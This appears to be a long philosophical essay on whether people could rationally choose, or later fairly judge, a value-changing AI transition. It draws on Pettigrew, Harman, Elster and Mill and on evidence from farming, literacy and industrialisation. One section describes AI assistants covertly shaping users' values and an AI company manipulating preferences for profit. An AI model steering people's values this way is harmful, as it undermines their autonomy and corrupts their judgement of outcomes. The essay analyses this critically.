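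Pettigrew makes the same point with statistics. If 70% of a large random sample of people like him valued parenthood highly, he could take 70% as the probability that he would too, and calculate as usual. Paul objects that a person who decides this way defers to others on a choice that should be her own. Pettigrew replies that he consults other people only to find out about himself, and would discard the survey if he learned that its respondents had nothing in common with him.

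Lyreskog and McKeown's example of astronauts also counts against their first premise. Many astronauts report a profound change in outlook after seeing the Earth from space, and no description fully conveys it. But later astronauts can learn from these reports how such changes tend to turn out, and that some turn out badly. Buzz Aldrin came back from the Moon to find "no project worth pouring myself into" and struggled with alcoholism for many years. A recruit who has read this knows something important about the value of the experience before she has been in space.

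However, all these replies depend on earlier cases, and the first radically enhanced person would have none. She might still choose rationally if her present life were so bad that almost anything would be better, as it could be if she were dying in severe pain. The first premise is too strong as a general rule, but it describes her position fairly well if she is healthy and contented.

Lyreskog and McKeown add in a footnote that refusing is different, because a person who stays as she is already knows the life she is choosing. That is true of a drug or an implant that few other people take, but not when everyone else's choices change the work, social life and institutions around her, because she can then no longer keep the life she knows.

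### Weighing present values against later ones

The simplest ways to judge a choice that will change a person's values are to use only their present values or only their later ones. Relying on the later ones can leave the person with no stable answer. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a novelist called Cheragh who knows that writing her book would raise her literary standards above what the book could meet. She would therefore regret writing it, but if she didn't write it, her standards would stay as they are and she would wish she had.

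Pettigrew's own answer is to use both sets of values. He treats a person as a kind of committee whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self estimates the probabilities, because she can take into account whatever the others knew. The values used in the decision are a weighted average of all the selves' values.

A simplified version leaves out past selves and puts every value on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a person's present values score staying as she is at 60 and changing at 20, while the values she would have later score staying at 30 and changing at 90. If *w* is the weight on her present values, the averages are:

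- staying: 60*w* + 30(1 − *w*)
- changing: 20*w* + 90(1 − *w*)

With equal weights, changing wins by 55 to 45. With a weight of 0.7 on present values, staying wins by 51 to 41. The two options tie at 48 when that weight is 0.6.

Pettigrew's full rule treats staying differently. It scores each option only by the values a person would actually hold if she chose it. Someone who stayed would never acquire the later values, so staying scores 60 whatever the weight:

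| Weight on present values | Changing | Staying, averaged over both sets | Staying, by present values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 62 | 42 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 48 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 41 | 51 | 60 |

Under the full rule, the tie moves to a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43, so equal weights favour staying. The two versions differ on whether a merely possible self's values should count in judging a life she would never live. Pettigrew's rule doesn't count them, which seems right for one person's decision. This also favours staying in this example, because the rule ignores any objection her changed self would have to staying.

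### Nothing in the evidence fixes the weight

A perfect forecast could supply all four scores in this example but not *w*, because no observation of one's present or later outlook settles how much the present one ought to count against the later one. Pettigrew looks for rational limits on the weights and finds hardly any. Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, complains that his theory therefore gives little practical guidance, since the only rational requirement on the weights is that they add up to one.

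Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who share more of one's memories and values, partly because a person who weighted all her selves equally could feel alienated from her own decisions. By that standard, a posthuman's values would count for less the more they differed from one's own. But he had earlier worried that such weights would make people parochial. He wrote that "something has gone wrong" if someone refuses to adopt a child only because he would care about different things as a parent.

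Burri uses two cases to argue against favouring the values closest to one's present ones. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but he knows that once he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. If values closer to one's present ones deserve more weight, Fernando should bind himself to giving to charity and Fernanda should bind herself to buying portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's later values because they are morally better.

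That is hard to dispute when the alternative is a portrait of a cat. But applying the same method to an AI transition requires saying which values are better, and present and future people may disagree about that. Someone would have to settle their disagreement before choosing the weights, even though the weights were supposed to settle it.

The scores may not be comparable either. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. A person's values determine which outcomes she prefers, and by how much relative to other differences she cares about, but they don't provide a unit that her different selves share. If a point on the later scale is worth half a point on the present one, the later scores of 30 and 90 become 15 and 45. With equal weights, staying then wins by 37.5 to 32.5, even though only the conversion between the scales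 has changed.

Pettigrew proposes ways to match the scales. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are hard even between human lives. They would be harder still for someone whose new capacities gave her kinds of satisfaction that her earlier selves never had.

### Aspiration and adventure

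People make transformative choices without calculating. Callard explains how by distinguishing aspiration from adventure. Someone who aspires to appreciate wine can't yet taste what a connoisseur tastes, but she knows that there is something to learn and who might teach her. Her reasons are provisional, and they improve as she learns. Callard's example of adventure is a young American who sets off for Europe to "find herself", with no particular idea of what she will find.

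Blackford applies the distinction to radical enhancement, which Callard does not discuss. People who want to become parents or doctors have watched others do it. They have a rough idea of which of their values will change, they can ask for advice, and their openness to new values is usually enough for them to manage the change. The first radically enhanced people would have no role models or mentors, so their choice would be a dangerous adventure. Blackford sees this as a reason to proceed gradually.

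His argument helps explain why moderate enhancement worries people less, since some people already have abilities like those it would give. Someone who wanted a much better memory could talk to a person who has one. That person's experience would be an imperfect guide, because being born with a gift may differ from acquiring it at 50, but it would reveal far more than anyone could learn about a mind unlike any that has existed.

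The lack of predecessors would also be temporary if people changed a few at a time. The first volunteers would be adventurers, but those who followed could aspire to something they had seen. This requires some people to wait and watch. Blackford notes that societies can sometimes learn from others that are further into the same change. If an AI transition reached every country within a few years, no society would be far enough behind to learn from the others.

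### When a society chooses

Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future self as somebody else. This is a reasonable complaint about a decision to have a child or take a drug, but it has much less force when a society chooses, because many of the people who live with the result will in fact be somebody else. How much weight to give their values is therefore a question of justice. A woman who gives her later values a weight of 0.1 is unfair only to herself, but a government that does so is unfair to people who had no vote. A very high weight is unfair to everyone now alive, because it lets their values be overridden by those of people who do not yet exist, which the policy itself will help to create.

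People also differ in their present values, so there is no single set to weigh. If a population scores staying as it is at 60 on average, half the people could score it at 100 and the other half at 20. Someone looking only at the average would miss that the first half would regard the change as a disaster.

Those people might refuse to take part. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. He derives this duty from the value of making oneself, and if he is right, the same value should protect people who would rather not be remade. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* replies that Akhlaghi has not justified his claim to have found a new moral right and gives no independent argument for the duty. But people who refuse hardly need a new right, because ordinary rules about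 consent already forbid putting an implant in someone who doesn't want one.

These rules protect bodies much better than they protect ways of life. Deaf communities, for example, offer benefits that hearing communities do not. Parents who decline a cochlear implant, a device that gives some hearing, can keep those benefits available to their child only if enough other families also decline. A doctor can decline to use AI, but she cannot make her hospital or her patients prefer the way she works. If an AI transition changed people mainly through their surroundings, everyone's refusal could be respected, but refusing would no longer preserve much of what they wanted to keep.

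Curiosity is a poor reason to impose such a change on other people. A person may gamble with her own life to find out who she will become, but a government that did so with millions of lives would be acting like a couple who had a baby to learn what parenthood was like.

### When AI systems shape the values

Schools, churches and newspapers have long helped to form the values that people use to judge social change, and AI systems now do too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. It also cites a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

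Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of what might happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a record, *M*, of its user's values and updates it by a fraction *λ* of the gap between *M* and the user's current values, *V*. The assistant, other people and changing circumstances all influence the user's values, which also drift at random. The assistant's influence, *α*(*M* − *V*), draws users back towards what they used to value.

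If circumstances change at a steady rate, and we ignore random drift and the influence of other people, these equations imply that the user's values trail behind the ones that suit the new circumstances. The assistant multiplies this gap by 1 + *α*/*λ*. With *α* at 0.2 and *λ* at 0.1, the gap is three times as large as without an assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in and recommend assistants that adapt more readily.

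Their model counts people as better off the more closely their values fit their circumstances, though they say this is not an ethical claim. If an AI transition left people idle and powerless, assistants that helped them adapt would make them content with it, but that contentment would be an adaptive preference. Assistants that held on to people's old values would leave them less comfortable but better able to notice what they had lost. Whoever sets *α* and *λ* is therefore close to choosing the weight in Pettigrew's average, probably for many millions of people at once.

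An AI company could also change the scores. In the simplified example, staying won by 51 to 41 with a weight of 0.7 on present values. Suppose a company that profits from the change influences users so much that, on their later values, staying scores 0 and changing scores 100. Changing then wins by 44 to 42, even though the weight on present values is still 0.7. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry about nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing it. Their worry, as Pettigrew explains it, is that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

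Pettigrew's full rule would resist this particular manipulation, because it would still score staying at 60. But it uses present values regardless of how they were formed, and AI systems might have spent years shaping a society's values by the time it decided how much further to go.

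## Whether people judging afterwards would be reliable

Roden's case for waiting assumes that people who live after an AI transition could use what they had learned to judge it soundly. But if they would approve of almost any outcome once they were living in it, their approval would be very weak evidence that the outcome was good.

### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad of it later. In *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes choosing to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she realised she would be glad the next day that she had worked. This seems sensible, but she then considers a 14-year-old who is wondering whether to have a baby. The girl knows that if she has one, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. The same reasoning implies that she should have the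 baby now, yet she plainly ought to wait.

Harman thinks the girl could later be reasonably glad that her child exists, while admitting that it would have been better to wait. It would be a mistake for her to act on that future preference now, because what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, and she does not yet love this child. Beliefs work differently. If a better-informed future self will believe something, that may be a good reason to believe it now, because the truth will not have changed in the meantime.

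She would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties, so she can't use her gladness to decide. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and barely enough money to support them. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary decides against it, she will be mildly glad she was prudent. If she has the child, she will find the thought of life without it unbearable, so she will be much gladder about the worse choice.

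Harman thinks later gladness is still usually good evidence that a choice was the better one, since that is usually why people are glad of it. It stops being good evidence when it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading facts, arise from love for somebody, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last two conditions would be very common after an AI transition. The transition would change where people worked and whom they met, and therefore which children were born. After a century or so, almost everyone alive would owe their existence to it.

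They could still give useful testimony about their lives. A woman might be glad that the transition happened because she loves her children, and also report that she is lonely and has no say in how her town is run. In a later paper, *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015), Harman accepts that parents may mistake gladness that their children exist for evidence that parenthood improved their lives, but argues that it is generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives. An interviewer would therefore learn more by asking people how their lives were going than by asking whether they would undo the transition.

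Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) extends the problem to choices that people make for others. She retells a supposedly true story from the writer A. J. Liebling, in which an old French clown said that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father might well have predicted his son's gratitude, but that would not have justified him. Howard objects that anyone who reasons this way considers the child's attitudes in only one possible future. A son with sound legs would presumably not have reproached his father for sparing him. After an AI transition, nobody could ask the people who would have lived without it how they felt about their lives.

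### Attachment to the life one has

In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), a summary of his book, R. Jay Wallace defines affirmation as preferring that something in the past should not have been otherwise, and full regret as preferring that it should. People who are deeply attached to a person or a project affirm its existence. He argues that this commits them to affirming everything that was necessary for it to exist, which he calls the "affirmation dynamic". On his view, the young mother's love for her child commits her to affirming her decision to conceive.

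Affirming a decision afterwards does not make it right. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Here* (London Review of Books), describes a friend who breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, so you miss a plane that then crashes. You can't regret the broken promise, but your friend still should have kept it. People can also value something without affirming what caused it. A father can celebrate the firefighter who rescued his children while wishing there had been no fire. After a transition, people could welcome a cure for a disease that the transition had caused and still wish that neither had happened. It would be harder for them to wish that the transition had not happened if they had met their husband because of it.

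Wallace follows this reasoning to what he calls a modest form of nihilism. If someone's distant ancestors met in a refugee camp during a pointless war, anyone who loves that person is committed to affirming the war. By the same logic, the descendants of the survivors would be committed to affirming even a catastrophic AI transition.

Nagel finds this extravagant. He proposes a "statute of limitations", under which people may take most of the distant past as given and neither affirm nor regret it. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The View from Here* notes that Wallace offers little defence of the affirmation dynamic. People condemn wars without which they would never have been born, so attachment to their own lives evidently leaves some room for criticism. That attachment may still bias their judgement, including their verdicts on farming and industry, since their lives depend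 on both.

Wallace also discusses a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family and does his best work in Tahiti. Wallace thinks the painter should be deeply ambivalent, because the family he wronged still has a claim against him. The young mother's case is different because the person with the strongest complaint against her is her daughter, who is glad to be alive. An AI transition that harmed people would at first resemble the painter's case, because many of its victims would still be alive to object. After they died, it would come to resemble the mother's. Approval could therefore rise over the decades even if nothing had improved.

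### Adaptive preferences

Attachment concerns people and things that someone has reason to love. The philosopher Jon Elster's 1982 essay *Sour grapes* describes a less respectable process. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a process the person doesn't control adjusts it to what is available, relieving the strain of wanting something out of reach. The fox dislikes the grapes because he can't have them, so his dislike can't justify keeping them from him, though anyone who counted only satisfied wants would see no harm in doing so. The preface to a later edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* adds that if people's preferences were infinitely adaptive, any policy would satisfy them.

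A change of preference may also come from learning. Suppose a farm labourer moves reluctantly to a city and comes to prefer it. Elster suggests asking what would happen if he moved back. If he had learned something about city life, he would probably still prefer it, but if he had only got used to it, his taste for the country would return. The test is imperfect, since an addict's preferences may also survive a move. It also requires that people can return to their earlier way of life, which they could not do after a transition that reorganised the whole of society.

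Elster gives two other signs that a preference is not adaptive. One is that people know they are free to do otherwise. The other is that they want many things they can't have, which suggests that they haven't adjusted their wants to fit their situation. People who constantly complained about life after the transition but chose to stay in it would therefore be more reliable judges than people who had no complaints and no alternative.

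Discontent can also mislead. A 1949 study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. One of Elster's explanations is that soldiers allow themselves to want promotion once it becomes common and fair. A transition that gave people more freedom might similarly make them less satisfied, because they would start to want things they had thought they could never have.

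Some philosophers think Elster's successors have been too critical of adaptation. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and uses people's own appraisal of their preferences to identify which are worth having. For example, a man who can no longer run might take up painting, know exactly why he did so, and be right to love it. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) locates the fault in covert influence, meaning causes that the person is necessarily unaware of, so it would fault the fox's preference but not the painter's.

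Covert influence is a particular worry with AI. Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, doubted that rulers could deliberately make their subjects content, because he thought rulers could have this effect only when they weren't trying to. An AI assistant that talked privately with each person for years might be able to do it deliberately, since even short conversations can change beliefs.

### Judges who know both sides

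John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), proposed a way to rank pleasures that also applies to ways of life. One pleasure is better than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer it, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to do so. If these judges disagree, the majority's judgment is final. Mill discounts a fool's preference for his own life over Socrates' life because the fool knows only his own.

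Mill's judges must have experienced both kinds of pleasure and be equally capable of enjoying both. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" and says it dies in most people if their work and company give them no chance to use it. They then turn to lesser pleasures because they can no longer enjoy anything else. Someone who used to love difficult books but has read only AI summaries for 20 years has experienced both, but may no longer be a competent judge.

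People born after an AI transition would fail the test because they had never lived without advanced AI. People alive now also fail it because, like Mill's fool, they know only their own side of the question. The best candidates would be those who lived through the change as adults. But they would have grown older over the same period, so they might blame the transition for the effects of ageing. Within a lifetime they would all be dead, unless ageing had been cured.

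A radically enhanced person might not be an ideal judge of the change, even if she could still use her old abilities, as Bostrom hopes. Similarly, a professor who gives up reading for a week does not find out what it is like to be illiterate, because she still thinks like someone who reads and knows that the week will end.

A society could train judges by letting people try both ways of life. Elster considers such a policy and warns that people reared in the country every second year would choose with better information but "have less substance as persons". They might learn to compare the two ways of life well without ever belonging to either. Mill also asks his judges to compare ways of life apart from their moral attributes and their consequences, so even perfect judges would not settle whether the transition had been unjust to the people it pushed aside.

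### How much approval would prove

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether people would have objected to a bad outcome. Suppose someone thinks beforehand that a transition is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and then hears that the people living after it approve. Let *a* be the probability that they would approve of a good outcome, and *b* the probability that they would approve of a bad one. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives:

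P(good, given approval) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.90, their approval raises the probability that the outcome is good from 0.50 only to about 0.51. If *b* is 0.20, it rises to about 0.83. Disapproval can be worked out in the same way:

| Probability of approving a bad outcome | Probability it is good if they approve | Probability it is good if they disapprove |
|---|---|---|
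| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

In the first row, an observer learns much more from disapproval than from approval, because people who adapt to nearly everything seldom complain. The soldiers' frustration suggests that approval could even be evidence of a bad outcome. If freedom made people so demanding that they approved of a good outcome with a probability of only 0.60, while people in a bad one adapted and approved with a probability of 0.90, then approval would lower the probability that the outcome was good to 0.40.

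Large numbers of witnesses would add less evidence than one might expect. If *a* is 0.95, it would take 29 independent verdicts from people who approve of bad outcomes 90% of the time to match one verdict from someone who approves of them 20% of the time. The verdicts of a billion people who had all grown up with the same few AI assistants would not be independent.

The calculation also assumes that something besides approval makes an outcome good. Someone who denied this could say that people never approve of bad outcomes, because approving of an outcome makes it good. But she would then have to welcome any transition that persuaded or drugged people into liking it.

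### The authority of present values

Circumstances have also shaped people alive now. Nobody has ever been able to avoid death, and most adults have had to work. Even if immortality and idleness were splendid, people who could not have them might say that death gives life meaning and work gives it dignity, as the fox in the fable calls the grapes he can't reach sour.

This does not show that they are wrong. Elster observes that a belief produced by wishful thinking can still be true, and that the person may even have good reasons for it, though those reasons are not why they hold it. The same applies to values. If people would have praised work whatever its worth, their praise is poor evidence of its worth, but their arguments for it may still be good. Later people's arguments should also be judged on their merits.

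The same calculation applies to present disapproval. Suppose people now would condemn a good transition with a probability of 0.80, because it is unfamiliar, and a bad one with a probability of 0.90. Their condemnation would then lower the probability that the transition is good only from 0.50 to about 0.47. Pettigrew's weighting would count both present and later values, but it would not correct for the circumstances that distorted either.

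It would be wrong to dismiss what later people say simply because they have adapted. *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) describes a similar problem with disabled people who deny that disability makes them worse off. Routinely mistrusting them is an injustice, but people also adapt to mistreatment and say they are satisfied, and believing them can leave the mistreatment in place. We could make either mistake about posthumans, by assuming that they can't really be happy or by accepting every report that they are.

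### What would make later testimony informative

Later approval would be better evidence if people could easily have withheld it. They would need to be free to criticise the new order without losing their income, to hear from others who disliked it, and to use AI systems whose makers had no stake in whether people approved. If they had all this and still approved, they would be less likely to have merely adapted. Formal permission to complain would not be enough if an AI assistant gently talked each person out of complaining.

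Communities that had stayed largely as they were would supply some of the missing comparisons. Elster's labourer would have somewhere to return to, and people who had lived in both kinds of society could serve as Mill's judges. If many people moved in each direction, and most of those who had tried both settled in the same kind of society, that would be strong evidence in its favour. The evidence would still have gaps, because people who choose to live without AI may be unusual to begin with, and a village without AI in a world run by it would not be much like a village today.

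Diaries, recordings and surveys from before the transition would also help, especially if researchers later repeated the same questions and people had written down in advance what they would count as a failure. The translator whose work is no longer needed could describe what it had meant to her. Readers a century later might not feel the loss, but they could ask whether they had found something to replace it or had only stopped missing it. They would need the original words, because an AI system that summarised old diaries could leave out whatever its makers preferred people to forget. A later society could still restore free speech or found a village without AI, but these accounts would have to be collected while the people who could give them were alive.

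## Evidence from history: farming, literacy and industrialisation

Farming, literacy and industrialisation changed people as well as their tools, so they are the closest precedents for an AI transition. The last foragers before farming left no written records, but archaeologists can measure some of what farming did to people's bodies. Psychologists have compared people who can read with people who can't, and economic historians have spent decades studying what industrialisation did to British workers.

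### Farming

Farming developed too slowly for anyone to foresee many of its consequences. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, note that its typical features appeared in the Fertile Crescent of western Asia from about 20,000 to 9,000 years ago. No generation chose between foraging and farming as complete ways of life. A family that sowed some wild grain could expect more food, but it could not have foreseen that farming would lead to landlords, or to settlements large enough for measles to keep spreading.

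Diamond (1987) argued in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* that farming made most people worse off. His main example is Dickson Mounds, a burial site in Illinois with some 800 skeletons, where foragers gave way to intensive maize farmers around AD 1150. The farmers had nearly 50% more tooth defects indicating malnutrition than the foragers, four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia, and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19. Diamond adds that the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, spent 14 hours a week or less getting food. A more recent review, *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*, cites evidence that among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, those who spend more time farming have less leisure.

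The life expectancy figures are not very secure. If farming families had more children, a larger share of the dead would be children, and the average age at death in a cemetery would fall even if nobody's chances of survival had changed. The lesions are better evidence. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025) report in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* that such lesions predict markers of immune function in living adults, so they carry some information about health.

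Height is the most widely used measure, because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 separate analyses from several continents, though in some regions height stayed the same or increased. But Europe's early farmers were partly a different population from the foragers they replaced, and may have had genes for shorter bodies. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found a steep fall in genetically predicted height when farming arrived.

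Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effects of genes and living conditions on height. They predicted the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from DNA and compared the predictions with estimates from their long bones. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were on average 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers before them. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Adjusting for general ancestry as well shrank the gap to 2.82 cm, and chance would produce a gap of that size about 12% of the time. Marciniak and colleagues think this second adjustment overcorrects, because it partly counts the same genes twice. The finding is still only suggestive, because the comparison includes just 23 foragers and 46 early farmers, and the DNA prediction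 explains only 8% of the variation in height.

Even a real fall in height is hard to interpret. Stock and Wells report that in many regions bodies began shrinking before farming arrived. According to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, early Mediterranean farmers may have grown less because they put energy into having more children, not simply because they were in poor health. Different measures of health can also give conflicting results. In Marciniak and colleagues' sample, height had recovered by the Bronze Age, but 12 of the 13 Bronze Age skeletons complete enough to check had at least one mark of childhood stress.

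Where living conditions did stunt people, recovery was very slow. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes a gradual recovery over 6,000 years, or more than 200 generations of 28 years each, based on 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe.

Diamond explains why people kept farming anyway. Farms fed far more people per square mile, and settled mothers could have a child every two years instead of every four. Food was plentiful until the population caught up, and by then there were too many people to return to hunting and gathering. Because a hundred malnourished farmers could outfight one healthy hunter, bands that refused to farm lost their land to bands that farmed.

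One reply, Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?*, argues that Diamond mostly misses the Malthusian mechanism, in which population growth uses up the gains from better technology. Diamond does describe this mechanism briefly, so the two accounts are closer than the reply suggests. The reply also describes farming as an enormous boost to the calories people could get from an hour's work. If both accounts are right, the early adopters were better off and would have said so truthfully, but farming left their descendants worse off. People's judgement of farming would therefore have depended heavily on how long after its adoption they made it.

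*Agriculture was a mistake* (2016) points out that Diamond never defines "mistake", and that seven billion people would not exist without farming. Farming was probably a great success if judged by total welfare, but Diamond may be right if it is judged by average welfare over the first few thousand years.

Farming also changed human bodies permanently. Most early European farmers could not digest lactose, the sugar in milk, as adults, but many of their descendants can. The evidence suggests that this change, which Roden mentions, has a grimmer history than a natural enhancement in which people kept cows and gained a new source of food.

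*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) combined about 7,000 fat residues from ancient pots with DNA from prehistoric people. Europeans used milk widely from the start of farming, but the gene for digesting it did not become common until about 2000 BC. The amount of milk people used in a given time and place did not help to explain the gene's spread, but signs of famine and disease did. Compared with a model of constant selection, the DNA evidence was 689 times more probable under a model in which swings in population (a sign of food crises) drove the change, and 284 times more probable under one in which density of settlement (a sign of infection) drove it.

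The proposed explanation is that people without the gene drank milk anyway, usually with little harm. About 92% of British people who lack it today mainly use fresh cow's milk. But for someone already starving or sick, the resulting diarrhoea could be fatal. Stock and Wells instead emphasise that milk helped children grow where crops were unreliable. If the famine explanation is right, the ability to digest milk spread because people who lacked it died, but a comparison of human abilities before and after would show only the gain.

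### Literacy

The best-known early warning about writing is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that it will weaken memory, because people who rely on external marks will stop exercising their memories. He also warns that they will read a great deal without being taught, and so seem wise when they are not. Socrates adds that a written text gives the same answer whatever one asks it, an objection that does not apply to a chatbot.

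The first farmers could see the benefits of farming more easily than its harms. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus could see the harms of writing more easily than its benefits, because he knew the value of a trained memory but had no experience of libraries, written law or algebra. So neither the benefits nor the harms of a great change are always easier to see in advance.

Modern research seems to contradict Thamus. According to *Schooling, Local Knowledge and Working Memory*, illiterate people usually do worse than literate people at recalling word lists and stories and at repeating digits backwards. A study of older adults in India, *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function*, found that illiterate people did much worse in every kind of mental ability it tested, even though its participants averaged less than a year of schooling. One of its explanations is that illiterate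 people get worse jobs and fewer chances to use their minds.

But these studies compare people who can read with people who can't in societies that already depend on reading, whereas Thamus was comparing life before writing with life after it. A better test would look at people from a culture without writing who had trained to remember long poems. *A Review about Functional Illiteracy* notes that oral cultures have better long-term memory of this kind, because they preserve their songs by rote, so Thamus may have been right about the skill he had in mind. An AI transition could cause the same confusion. If researchers found in 2060 that people who did not use AI reasoned badly, that might show only how hard life had become for them.

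In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan to look for changes in how people thought. He compared villagers who had never been to school with people who had some education or worked on the new collective farms. In one task he told them that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there were. Many unschooled villagers declined to say, because they had never been there. When he showed them a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which did not belong, many kept the log because the tools were useless without it. Luria concluded that schooling and collective work had given people a new, more abstract way of thinking.

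Luria's critics doubt that the villagers lacked this ability. A man who says that he speaks only about what he has seen, and that he cannot speak about these bears because he has not seen them, is reasoning with a valid syllogism. He has refused to accept a stranger's premise, which was perhaps sensible during Stalin's collectivisation of farming. Luria's groups also differed in much more than literacy. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole later worked among the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script at home without going to school. They found that schooling affected performance on logic problems more than literacy did, and that learning the script brought narrower skills.

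Luria also made a value judgement when he treated sorting objects by abstract category as the higher form of thought, since for a carpenter it is better to group the log with the saw.

Brain imaging avoids some of these problems. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults while they looked at words, faces, houses and other images or listened to speech. Ten were illiterate, 22 had not gone to school as children but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned to read at school. Including the adults who learned late allowed the researchers to separate the effects of reading from those of schooling.

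Learning to read had large effects on the brain. In people who could read, a patch on the underside of the left half of the brain responded strongly to writing, and written sentences activated most of the network that handles speech. In one region that processes speech sounds, the response to spoken sentences roughly doubled. Nearly all these changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

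Dehaene and colleagues also looked for losses from learning to read, because the brain did not evolve for reading and must use tissue that would otherwise do something else. In the area that responds to writing, illiterate adults responded more strongly to faces than 11 literate adults of similar social background. This difference was statistically significant, but the trend across all 63 people was not, and reading did not weaken the response in the area most sensitive to faces. Dehaene and colleagues left open whether good readers are worse at recognising faces.

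Later work makes that less likely. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019) studied another group of people with varying levels of literacy in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*. Reading did not harm the areas that respond to faces, houses or tools, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' summary, *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, in which five-year-olds spent two weeks learning either letters or spoken language skills. Where the response to words grew, the response to faces did not shrink. But two weeks was too short to produce a brain area specialised for words, so the trial could have missed a slower trade-off.

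One of the researchers on the 2019 study concluded that "learning to read is good for you". That is a fair summary of the effect of reading on vision, but Thamus was worried about memory and wisdom, which scans of the visual system can't measure. The findings also came more than 2,300 years after his warning, when reading was so useful that hardly anyone would have given it up, whatever the scans had found.

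### Industrialisation

People who lived through Britain's industrial revolution saw more of what was happening to them, but they disagreed about it from the start, as Koot (2012) recounts in *The Standard of Living debate and Britain's industrial revolution*. The poet Robert Southey thought the factory system was degrading its workers. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay replied in 1830 with figures on deaths and poor relief, and mocked Southey for judging an economy by the look of its cottages.

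Macaulay also made a forecast that he expected many readers to think insane. He wrote that 50 million people would live in these islands by 1930, and that they would be better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his own day. The population in 1931 was about 46 million, and their living standards had improved as he predicted. A well-informed person could therefore get the direction of an enormous change right a century ahead. But Southey had claimed that factories were bad for the people in them, not that Britain would stay poor, so Macaulay's correct forecast does not show that Southey was wrong.

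Economic historians have since tried to measure how those people fared. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* estimates that British income per person, in 1970 US dollars, rose from $399 in 1760 to $498 in 1830 and $804 in 1860. Ordinary workers gained much less than these averages suggest. Feinstein, in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, adjusted wages for prices, unemployment, family size and the costs of living in towns, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, or about 0.2% a year at most.

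In *Engels' Pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew, the profit rate doubled, and profits took a larger share of national income. He named this gap between wages and output after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. After the middle of the century, wages rose along with output.

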